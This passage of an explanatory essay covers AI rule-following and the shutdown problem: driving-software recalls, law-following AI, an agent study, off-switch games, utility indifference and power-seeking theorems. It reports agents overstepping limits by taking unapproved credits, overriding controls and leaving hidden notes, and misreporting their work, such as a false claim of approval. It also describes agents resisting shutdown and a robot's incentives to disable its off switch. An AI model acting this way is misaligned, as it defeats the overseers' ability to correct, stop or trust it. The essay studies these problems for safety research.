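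The strict version stops the robot from accepting a penalty in exchange for a higher score, but it depends on how the makers define and detect a violation. They have to decide whether one wheel on the painted lines counts as using the crossing, and whether driving along the kerb beside it does. The robot then needs a map or a camera to locate the crossing. If the map omits a crossing painted last week, the constraint doesn't apply there. Any such gap lets the robot earn 15 points an hour instead of 10, so a strict constraint still leaves room for specification gaming. If the robot controls the camera that detects crossings, pointing it elsewhere would work as well as the bucket did for the agent with the tomato plants.

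A limit of exactly zero violations may also be impossible to meet. On an icy street every route carries some chance of skidding onto the crossing, and the robot may only be able to eliminate that risk by staying in the depot. The makers then have to allow a small risk. To choose its size they must weigh deliveries against violations, which is the comparison the constraint was supposed to stop the robot from making.

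### Rolling stops and school buses

Two recalls of driving software in the United States show how a vehicle can break traffic law without taking fines into account. In one, Tesla had programmed the violation into its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software, which still needed a human driver's supervision. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* explains that the "rolling stop" feature let a car pass through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping.

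The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, published the details in a recall filing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, the car rolled through only if it met seven conditions:

- The driver had enabled the feature.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
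- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* points out that most American states require a full stop even when every condition on the list is met. A car with every sensor working could follow its programming perfectly and still break the law, because the engineers had written a more permissive rule than the legislature had. When Tesla recalled the cars in January 2022, NHTSA put the number potentially affected at 53,822. A single software release had given all of them the same exception, and an update removed it.

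The cause is less clear in the case of Waymo, whose driverless taxis in Texas drove past school buses that were displaying their stop signals. State law requires drivers to stop for such buses and remain stopped, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, cites that law in its own inquiry. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes and that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

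The public record doesn't establish that the cars' perception was at fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes the sensors that detect people and prevent collisions as fully functional throughout, mentions no collisions, and gives no cause. The software might have misread the bus's signals, or recognised them and misjudged how long it had to wait. Finding the fault also took more than one attempt. Waymo had updated all the affected vehicles by 17 November, but the Austin school district said violations continued after the updates, with five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

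Tesla's engineers chose the illegal behaviour themselves, and Waymo treated its cars' behaviour as a fault, so neither recall is evidence that a car learned to break the law because the fine was too small. So far, the documented problem with physical robots has mostly been stating the law correctly and getting the software to apply it on the road.

### Why three laws are not enough

The writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for governing robots in his story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must also protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) note in *Law-Following AI* that these laws are generally not considered a serious proposal for AI safety, and the example of the delivery robot helps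 explain why.

If the ranking is strict, the smallest chance of injuring someone outweighs any order. The robot might hit a pedestrian whenever it moves, so it can't leave the depot. But one of the parcels may contain medicine, so staying in the depot might also allow someone to come to harm, and no available action satisfies the highest law.

If the robot treats the laws as weights to add up, they become penalties again and can cancel out. This happens in "Runaround", where a man casually tells an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous place. His order has little force, and the robot's makers have given it an unusually strong tendency to protect itself. The robot ends up circling the pool at the distance where the order and the self-protection balance.

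The main difficulty is the word "harm". A robot that uses an empty pedestrian crossing injures nobody and breaks none of the three laws, although it commits a traffic offence. The laws don't mention theft, fraud or trespass either. The makers could stretch "harm" to cover all of these, but they would have to decide what counts as harm in thousands of situations, as legislatures and courts already do.

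### Agents that read the law for themselves

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be designed to refuse actions that break existing law, even when the person they work for orders them. The law would impose duties on these agents without giving them rights. Earlier legal scholars tended to assume that someone would have to translate each law into computer code, but current language models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, and they can look up court decisions. The article covers software agents that could do anything a human expert does at a computer, not physical robots.

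O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following AI with what they call an AI henchman. Both are loyal to the person they serve, but a henchman breaks the law whenever that serves the person's interests on balance. It might still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a search. The comparison comes from legal philosophy. In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only as a way to predict what will happen to him, so he weighs the penalty for breaking it against his other interests. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a standard for their conduct and so treat it as a constraint. He called this attitude the internal point of view. O'Keefe and colleagues claim only that engineers can design a machine to act like someone with this attitude, not that the machine can hold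 it.

The article argues that punishing people after the event will often fail for the most dangerous agents. A sophisticated agent's illegal acts may be hard to detect, and the cause of the damage may be hard to prove. A company may have too little money to pay, and immunity rules protect much of government from lawsuits. Each of these lowers p or f in Becker's formula. An agent also does not fear prison and has no reason to testify against its owner for a lighter sentence. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator currently needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI henchmen in those jobs would remove that obstacle. The article therefore favours testing agents before a government may use them.

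The proposal doesn't cover every law. O'Keefe and colleagues think it is much more important for agents to avoid murder than jaywalking, and they would sometimes let an agent act when the law is uncertain. Under their proposal, the delivery robot might not have to avoid its shortcut.

One objection is that such a selective list achieves little. In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, the first post in an earlier series by O'Keefe, a critic argued that an AI which follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The reply was that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it. A better answer is that the henchman follows one person's preferences very well, and the law matters most when that person wants something criminal.

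Uncertain law is a harder problem. An agent could predict how a court would rule and act on the prediction, but it might include the chance of hiding evidence or bribing the judge. That would bring back a more sophisticated detection calculation. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid predictions of this kind, and they admit that some rules for government never reach a court. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything.

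Reliable obedience could also concentrate power. If every agent followed the courts, a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. Their case for following the law also rests on the law's democratic legitimacy, so it is much weaker where a dictator writes the laws.

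The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably obey any given set of constraints. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and use it to argue that agents won't follow the law by default, but it is equally a reason to doubt that engineers can build the law-following agents they want. Testing an agent before use helps only if it behaves the same way in use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both the technical feasibility of such agents and the legal question, and looks to Spanish law for a comparable entity that has duties but not full legal personhood. More than forty scholars discussed the research agenda at a workshop in August 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas but does not present them as a consensus.

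For now, the proposal describes a goal better than it explains how to reach it. It is most convincing for government, where penalties after the fact are weakest and refusing to carry out an illegal order matters most.

### How often agents break written rules

Researchers can already measure whether agents keep to simpler rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave language-model agents seven realistic computing jobs. Each job had written rules, an official way to do the work and a shortcut. The instructions never mentioned the shortcut, so an agent had to come across it in the files and tools. A program then checked the state of the system to see what the agent had done, without relying on the agent's own account.

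| Job | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a ledger report through an audit | Reconcile the accounts and run the official check | Transfer funds into a restricted reserve so that the audit passes |
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Adjust the services and request an extension | Take credits from another team without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request more quota | Submit it from an account with higher privileges |
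| Continue a software release during maintenance | Release in stages and pause if blocked | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before a cost limit ends it | Save the progress and request an extension | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
| Finish analyses before a machine is retired | Request an extension and submit with the official tool | Tamper with the controls that retire the machine |
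| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the approved handover queue | Leave hidden notes for later sessions |

Each job came in eight versions. Ten models attempted every version three times, making 1,680 runs, or 210 per version. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the counts for the baseline and the blocked route. The other counts below follow from the total and the differences they report.

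| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical, with existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

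Overall, the agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The rules permitted 18 of those shortcuts and were vague about another 14, so this figure is not quite a rate of rule-breaking. In the 1,050 runs where the rules clearly forbade the shortcut, agents took it 54 times, which is also 5.1 percent. Of these breaches, 37 happened when the official route was blocked. When it was open, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2 percent.

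Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, far more than any other change. Telling agents that success was critical had no effect. In one blocked version of the budget job, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were both 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later.

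The written rules influenced the agents, which took the shortcut about four times as often when it was permitted as when it was forbidden. They rarely took it when it was useless, which suggests that they used it to complete the task. The results don't closely match Becker's offender, since the agents took slightly more shortcuts under monitoring and such an offender should break fewer rules when someone is watching. However, the baseline had only four cases, which left little room for a fall, and the agents faced no fine for being caught.

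Google's Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 percent, and together they account for 66.3 percent of all cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2 percent, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never took a shortcut. Three jobs, those about the cloud budget, the software release and the retiring machine, produced 84.9 percent of the cases. The estimated gap between the Gemini models and the rest is 14.8 percentage points, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few models and jobs. The 95 percent interval runs from 3.4 to 28.4 points when the calculation allows for the choice of both jobs and models.

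A later review of the 86 cases, done largely by other language models, confirmed 83 as shortcuts taken to complete the job. The other three look like scoring errors. In 74 of the 83, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant rules or limits before acting. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains few of the cases, though opening a document doesn't prove that the agent took it in. Some final reports were also false. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the agents were planning strategically against their users.

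These jobs were short simulations in which nobody could get hurt, and the high rate in the blocked version applies only when a workable shortcut is available. Agents have done much more outside a simulation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

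Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also tried three simple remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three jobs with the most shortcuts. Without a remedy, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking rules reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did stating the specific prohibition in the instructions. The third remedy gave the models an official way to report that the job was blocked, and counted the report as finishing the job. This also reduced the number to 4, and 14 of the 18 runs ended with an accepted report. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more than Gemini 3 Flash under all three remedies. But in one run with the reporting tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro overrode the maintenance controls, completed the release, and then reported that it had been blocked.

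## Why being stopped or corrected counts as a loss

An order to stop is a rule too, but a robot that obeys it can lose all the points it would have earned during the rest of its shift. For the delivery robot, Omohundro's off-switch argument compares the points it can expect if it obeys with the points it can expect if it doesn't.

### What a stop costs

Suppose the delivery robot keeps to the lawful route and expects a 20 percent chance that the supervisor will stop it halfway through its eight-hour shift. A stop would cost it four hours at 10 points an hour, or 40 points, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. If disabling the switch takes working time worth 1 point and always succeeds, the robot gains 7 points by doing it. More generally:

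gain from disabling the switch = (fall in the chance of a stop × points a stop would cost) − cost of disabling it

If the robot would lose 40 points by being stopped, disabling the switch raises its expected score whenever the chance of a stop is above 2.5 percent. A more productive robot has more to lose. If it uses the pedestrian crossing and earns 15 points an hour, it would lose 60 points by being stopped, and disabling the switch raises its expected score by 11. The same calculation applies when a supervisor wants to rewrite the robot's objective, if the rewritten robot would deliver fewer parcels.

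*The shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), quotes Stuart Russell's version of the chess robot argument, which uses a more everyday task: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The calculation applies only if four things are true of the robot. Two of these are that it foresees being stopped and that it can affect whether this happens. Thornley points out that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, meets neither condition, since it doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so.

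The robot also has to value the later hours. Suppose that, at the start of the shift, it counts each hour's points at half the value of the previous hour's. The last four hours are then worth about 1.2 points to it and the expected loss is about 0.2, so giving up 1 point to disable the switch would leave it worse off. If the value falls by only 10 percent an hour, those four hours are worth about 22.6 points, and disabling the switch brings a net gain of about 3.5. Engineers could therefore make a robot safer by making it short-sighted, but it would also get worse at any job whose rewards come late. Thornley proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control whether someone presses its button later.

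Finally, the robot must give no weight to obedience, or too little. If leaving the switch alone were worth more than 7 points to it, it would do so. Thorstad's main objection to the informal argument, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another, so anyone making the argument has to specify what else the agent values and how much.

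Designers could add a penalty, say 10 points, for touching the off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, think this is the wrong approach. The robot would still lose by being stopped, so it would have a reason to look for ways to avoid this that the penalty doesn't cover, such as keeping the supervisor busy on the telephone. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a system that never has an incentive to resist, and they call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off.

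### Paying the robot to stop

The most direct way to remove the incentive is to compensate the robot for what it loses. Soares and colleagues studied this in a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function if they don't press the button and another, which rewards shutting down, if they do. The hard part is setting the size of the reward for shutting down.

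Suppose the delivery robot gets s extra points if it is stopped at the halfway point. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (40 + s) points. Suppose also that, by giving up 1 point, it could either disable the switch or make sure the supervisor presses it.

| Payment for being stopped | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Make sure of being stopped | Robot's choice |
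|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 79 | 39 | Disable it |
| 30 | 78 | 79 | 69 | Disable it |
| 40 | 80 | 79 | 79 | Leave it alone |
| 50 | 82 | 79 | 89 | Get itself stopped |

Compensation of 40 points makes the robot indifferent to whether the supervisor stops it, so it wouldn't give up even one point to change the odds. Because the robot loses points by interfering, any compensation between 35 and 41.25 points would work. That range narrows as the loss from interfering gets smaller. If the robot lost nothing by interfering, only compensation of exactly 40 points would work.

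Rewarding the robot too much for being switched off can also be dangerous. If it can't reach its own switch, it has to get a person to press it, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to make that happen. The delivery robot could drive at pedestrians until the supervisor switched it off. If it can reach the switch, it will turn itself off and be harmless but idle. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design in which every state had a negative reward except being off, which scored zero. That agent turned itself off as soon as it could.

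*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends a deliberate version of the same idea. An AI system whose goal is to be off would use any dangerous new ability, such as a way to escape human control, to shut itself down, so the shutdown would act as a tripwire. The article argues that the worry about manipulation is not so serious. The tripwire works best when the system can press the button more easily than it can frighten someone into pressing it, so where the button is placed is an important part of the design.

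The right payment also changes all the time. With two hours left, a stop costs the delivery robot 20 points, and a payment of 40 would make it want to be stopped. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, proposed a payment that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, it is:

payment after a stop = what the agent would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button − what it would expect to earn from shutting down if somebody did

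With this added reward, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and until then it gives up nothing to make a press more or less likely. It acts exactly as if it believed that nobody would ever press the button. This last property leads to two failures.

One problem is that the agent has no reason to make its helpers respond to the shutdown button. An agent managing a construction site, for example, might write the software for the heavy machinery. If the cranes ignored the button, shutting down would go badly, which would lower the second term in the formula. The agent's compensation for being shut down would rise by the same amount, so the agent would lose nothing. It therefore wouldn't spend even a minute making the cranes respond to the button. Armstrong's original version avoids this problem, but an agent built that way acts as if it had false beliefs and accepts bad gambles.

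The other failure is that the agent can use the button to escape bad luck. Suppose it will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. Now suppose it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the payment, which is what the agent would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button, is 10. The agent therefore gets 10 points whichever way the coin lands. An agent that can't build an arm might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment, so that people stop it and it collects the payment.

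Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about "if nobody pressed the button" might fix the problem with the coin. They are less hopeful about the cranes, because an agent that works exactly as if nobody will stop it has no reason to spend effort on being stoppable. It also isn't always obvious what stopping should mean. A robot that halts instantly in the middle of a junction endangers the people around it, but allowing it to finish what it is doing gives it an excuse to carry on.

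*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a further problem with timing. If the compensating reward matches only what the agent expects once it is within reach of the button, the agent may never go there. If it could gain even slightly by reusing the button's hardware for its own work, it would dismantle the button in advance, even though it would not have resisted being stopped.

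### Making the robot unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a stop as information, whereas compensation treats it as something that just happens to the robot. The robot in the paper tries to maximise what a person values without knowing exactly what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, tell the person the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

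Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and only the person knows which. Switching itself off earns the robot 0. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the person never makes mistakes, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot therefore gains 2 points from having a working switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

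People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

The robot waits only if this is more than 7, so e must be below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If a person is wrong one time in five, waiting is worth 6.8, and the robot bypasses her because it estimates that doing so is better for her. This can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the child to be able to switch the car off.

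The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates.

| Robot's probability that the plan is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18.2% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2.0% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

In the last row, the robot is certain that the plan is good. It has nothing to learn from the person, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her.

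With the same numbers, an order to stop can change the robot's estimate. Suppose the person errs 5 percent of the time and tells the robot to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is bad rises from 10 percent to about 68 percent, and going ahead is now worth about −10. The robot stops because, by its own calculation, stopping is better. If the person errs 20 percent of the time, the probability rises only to about 31 percent, and the robot still values the plan at +0.8.

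A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. But even a perfectly rational person can make the wrong choice if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the person and the machine have different information, and finds that the machine may disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a supervisor calls the robot back because the map shows a road as closed, but the robot can see that the road is open. If it can't tell her, it serves her interests by ignoring the order.

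Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't fix this, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a sensible plan to propose. The loss grows as it has more plans to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports the same trade-off between a robot that resists and one too inefficient to be useful. In the model, the person's choice is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could find out elsewhere whether the plan was good, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

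Carey mainly objects that all of this assumes the designers set up the robot's uncertainty correctly. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it scores the −50 outcome as +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5 percent of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the person could gain at best. Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the robot uses the same faulty scoring to decide whether to obey.

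Carey notes that wrong prior beliefs, the probabilities the machine starts with, would cause the same trouble. Suppose the delivery robot's plan is worth −20, but its designers gave that possibility a probability of zero, and the robot is certain the plan is worth +10. If it thinks that its supervisor errs 1 percent of the time, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9.9, so it acts. If the supervisor protests, the robot can only conclude that the supervisor has made a mistake, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the weight of the evidence, and a probability of zero therefore stays at zero.

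Soares and colleagues had raised a related worry, that a machine might be uncertain about how to achieve its goal but not about whether the goal is right. A machine told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study people's reactions to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

This objection is the most damaging because people want an off switch for cases where the designers got something wrong. Carey would therefore add a small, separate shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. In his example, the person orders the safe action and shuts the machine down if it disobeys. If the machine's response to shutdown orders is hard-coded, she earns 0.9 points on average. But a faulty machine that can bypass the module will do so, so the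 machine also needs a reason to keep the module working. Carey thinks designers could probably describe such a system within the same framework, but he doesn't provide one.

### Learning as if nobody had interfered

A robot may also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. Suppose a warehouse robot gets 3 points for sorting boxes indoors or 5 for carrying boxes in from the yard. It rains on half of all days, and if the robot is out in the rain, the supervisor overrides it and sends it back inside with no points. Going out therefore earns 2.5 points on average. A robot that learns from its average results will stay indoors, even on dry days if it can't predict which days those will be. The supervisor only wanted to keep the robot dry, but also taught it to avoid the yard.

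Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result, some methods learn the same best policy as they would have without interruptions, provided that each interruption is a forced change of policy and interruptions aren't too frequent. These methods are called off-policy because they can learn about one way of behaving while the robot behaves in another.

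Q-learning is the standard off-policy method, and a close relative called Sarsa is not off-policy. Both keep an estimate of how many points each action will lead to, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward received + estimated value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward received + estimated value of the next action actually taken

(Both usually shrink the second term a little, to give later rewards less weight.) In the yard, the best next action is to carry boxes, worth 5. Q-learning uses that 5 even on a rainy day when the supervisor has sent the robot back in, so going out gets a value of 5 and the robot chooses it over sorting. Sarsa uses what happened next, which was worth 5 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so going out gets a value of 2.5 and the robot learns to stay indoors.

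The limit on how often the robot is interrupted is necessary because the robot has to try carrying boxes sometimes to learn what carrying them is worth. If it rained every day, Q-learning would never learn that value. The method also needs the training program to record the interruption as a change to the robot's action. If the program instead recorded a power cut as something that happens in the yard half the time, Q-learning would also arrive at 2.5.

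A robot that ignores interruptions also fails to learn from them. The Q-learning robot goes out on every wet day and the supervisor has to fetch it, because it never learns that she has a reason for stopping it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a stop is the robot's best evidence about what people want. Orseau and Armstrong's result removes a bias from learning, but it doesn't give a robot that already plans ahead any reason to leave its switch alone.

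### No preference between long and short runs

Thornley asks which assumptions produce the problem. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the pressing. Another theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. If the proofs are right, a designer who wants an agent that reliably leaves the button alone has to violate at least one of the conditions.

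Thornley's proposal gives up the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Indifference still counts as a ranking, and a small improvement to either option ends it. If 40 points of compensation make the delivery robot exactly indifferent between a stopped shift and a full one, a single extra parcel at the end of the full shift gives it a reason to resist being stopped. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, in which an agent has no preference between two options and may still have none after one of them improves slightly. People have such gaps too. Someone who can't choose between two very different careers usually still can't after one of them offers an extra ten pounds a year.

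Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between outcomes that last the same length of time. The delivery robot would prefer 80 points to 70 in an eight-hour shift and 40 points to 35 in a four-hour shift, but it would have no preference between a four-hour shift and an eight-hour one, whatever the scores. If disabling the switch lowers the score by 1 point, the robot ends a four-hour shift with 39 points instead of 40 and an eight-hour shift with 79 instead of 80. Tampering makes the outcome worse at each length, and the longer shift it might bring doesn't count in its favour, so nobody has to calculate the right compensation.

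Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues, a group that includes Thornley, trained agents this way in 2026. The agents moved around small grids and collected coins. Each game ended after a fixed number of steps unless the agent reached a button that made it longer. The training reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same length, which pushed it to vary. The researchers then measured two things:

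neutrality = −Σ (probability of each length × log₂ of that probability)

usefulness = the average, over the lengths the agent brings about, of (coins it collects ÷ the most it could expect to collect at that length)

With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.81 if it chooses one three-quarters of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. Cullen and colleagues also extended the approach to language models.

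An agent can score high on neutrality without leaving a button alone, since one that picks at random between a short game and a longer one postpones its own end about half the time. The delivery robot had a reason not to tamper only because tampering would lose it a point. The proposal therefore depends on resistance always losing the agent something it cares about, however little.

Thorstad objects that such agents would be bad at their jobs. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the longer one offers 100. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and collects 100. A neutral agent does so only half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum score for usefulness because it collected every coin available at each length. This loss can grow without limit. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying tax whether or not he goes to jail, but overlooks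 that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Some of that loss is intended, since an agent that will do anything to lengthen its run for more coins is likely to disable its off switch. But working longer is often harmless. If a flat battery counts as the end of a run, the time the delivery robot spends recharging would count as a loss and the extra hours of work as no gain, so its owners would have to send it to the charger themselves.

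Thorstad suspects that designers may not need to make this sacrifice. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes could prefer to keep working, then prefer to stop once someone asks. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering with their shutdown buttons and thought it would be difficult. Thorstad replies that the difficulty matters only for agents that don't already respect requests.

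His example leaves out a dog that obeys every order it hears but runs off when it sees its owner about to speak. An agent has to obey the requests it receives and not prevent others from being made, even when its task is unfinished. Current agents don't always obey even the requests they receive. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent stop requests to seven models and gave them a way to check that the requests were genuine, but no model complied in every scenario.

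## What the mathematical theorems on power-seeking prove

Whether a robot loses anything when someone stops it depends on its objective. The delivery robot can no longer deliver parcels, but a robot whose objective was to be off would lose nothing. Omohundro treated such goals as perverse exceptions. Researchers have since tried to prove a similar claim by counting how many of a machine's possible objectives would favour staying on.

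### Counting objectives

Suppose the delivery robot must end up in one of four states and stay there: off, at the depot, at the charging station or at the post office. Nobody knows its objective, so we model it by drawing each state's reward independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each state has the same chance of getting the highest reward, so being off is best for one objective in four. With n alternatives to being off, being off is best for one objective in n + 1. With 99 alternatives, the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown under 99 objectives in 100.

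Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this idea into a general theory, which they published at a conference in 2021. Their agent lives in a Markov decision process and collects a reward in each state. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different objectives from there:

power of a state = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average, over objectives, of (the most the agent could collect from that state onwards − the reward of the state itself)

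Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value a reward keeps if it arrives one step later. The formula subtracts the reward of the current state because the agent can't control which state it is already in. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A robot that is off collects the same reward, R, at every step, which adds up to R ÷ (1 − γ). Subtracting R and multiplying by (1 − γ) ÷ γ gives R again. R is a random number between 0 and 1, which averages 1/2, so the off state has a power of 1/2. If the robot is instead in a room with two positions and can stay or move at each step, it can settle in whichever position has the higher reward. The higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the robot's power is 2/3. With nine such positions, it would be 9/10.

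### What "most" means

These values depend on which objectives are likely. If the only possible objective rewarded being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on such an assumption, so they compared each objective with versions that rearrange the same rewards among the states.

Suppose an objective gives the four end states rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states. The off state gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. The same split holds for any four different numbers, so the result requires no assumption about which numbers are likely.

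In the theorems, a claim is true for "most" objectives if, whatever objective the count starts from, at least as many rearrangements support the claim as oppose it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split is enough and rearrangements that do neither don't count.

Turner and colleagues prove that one state has at least as much power as another, for most objectives, if its options include a copy of the other's options, meaning the same pattern of possible moves but possibly through different states. Under further conditions, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most objectives. The shutdown result applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For most objectives, such an agent won't settle permanently in any given state if it could settle in others. It may pass through a state where it idles, but it can't leave the off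 state, so for most objectives it must avoid shutdown.

The video game Pac-Man illustrates the theorems. The player dies if it runs into a nearby ghost, but it can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going another way. Avoiding the ghost is best for most objectives, even though most of those objectives are nothing like the game's usual score.

The theory also suggests that most objectives give a robot a reason not to break a vase straight away, since breaking it removes options. The robot that had to carry a box past a vase was an exception, because its objective favoured knocking the vase over. A result about most objectives may therefore not hold for the particular objective that designers give a robot.

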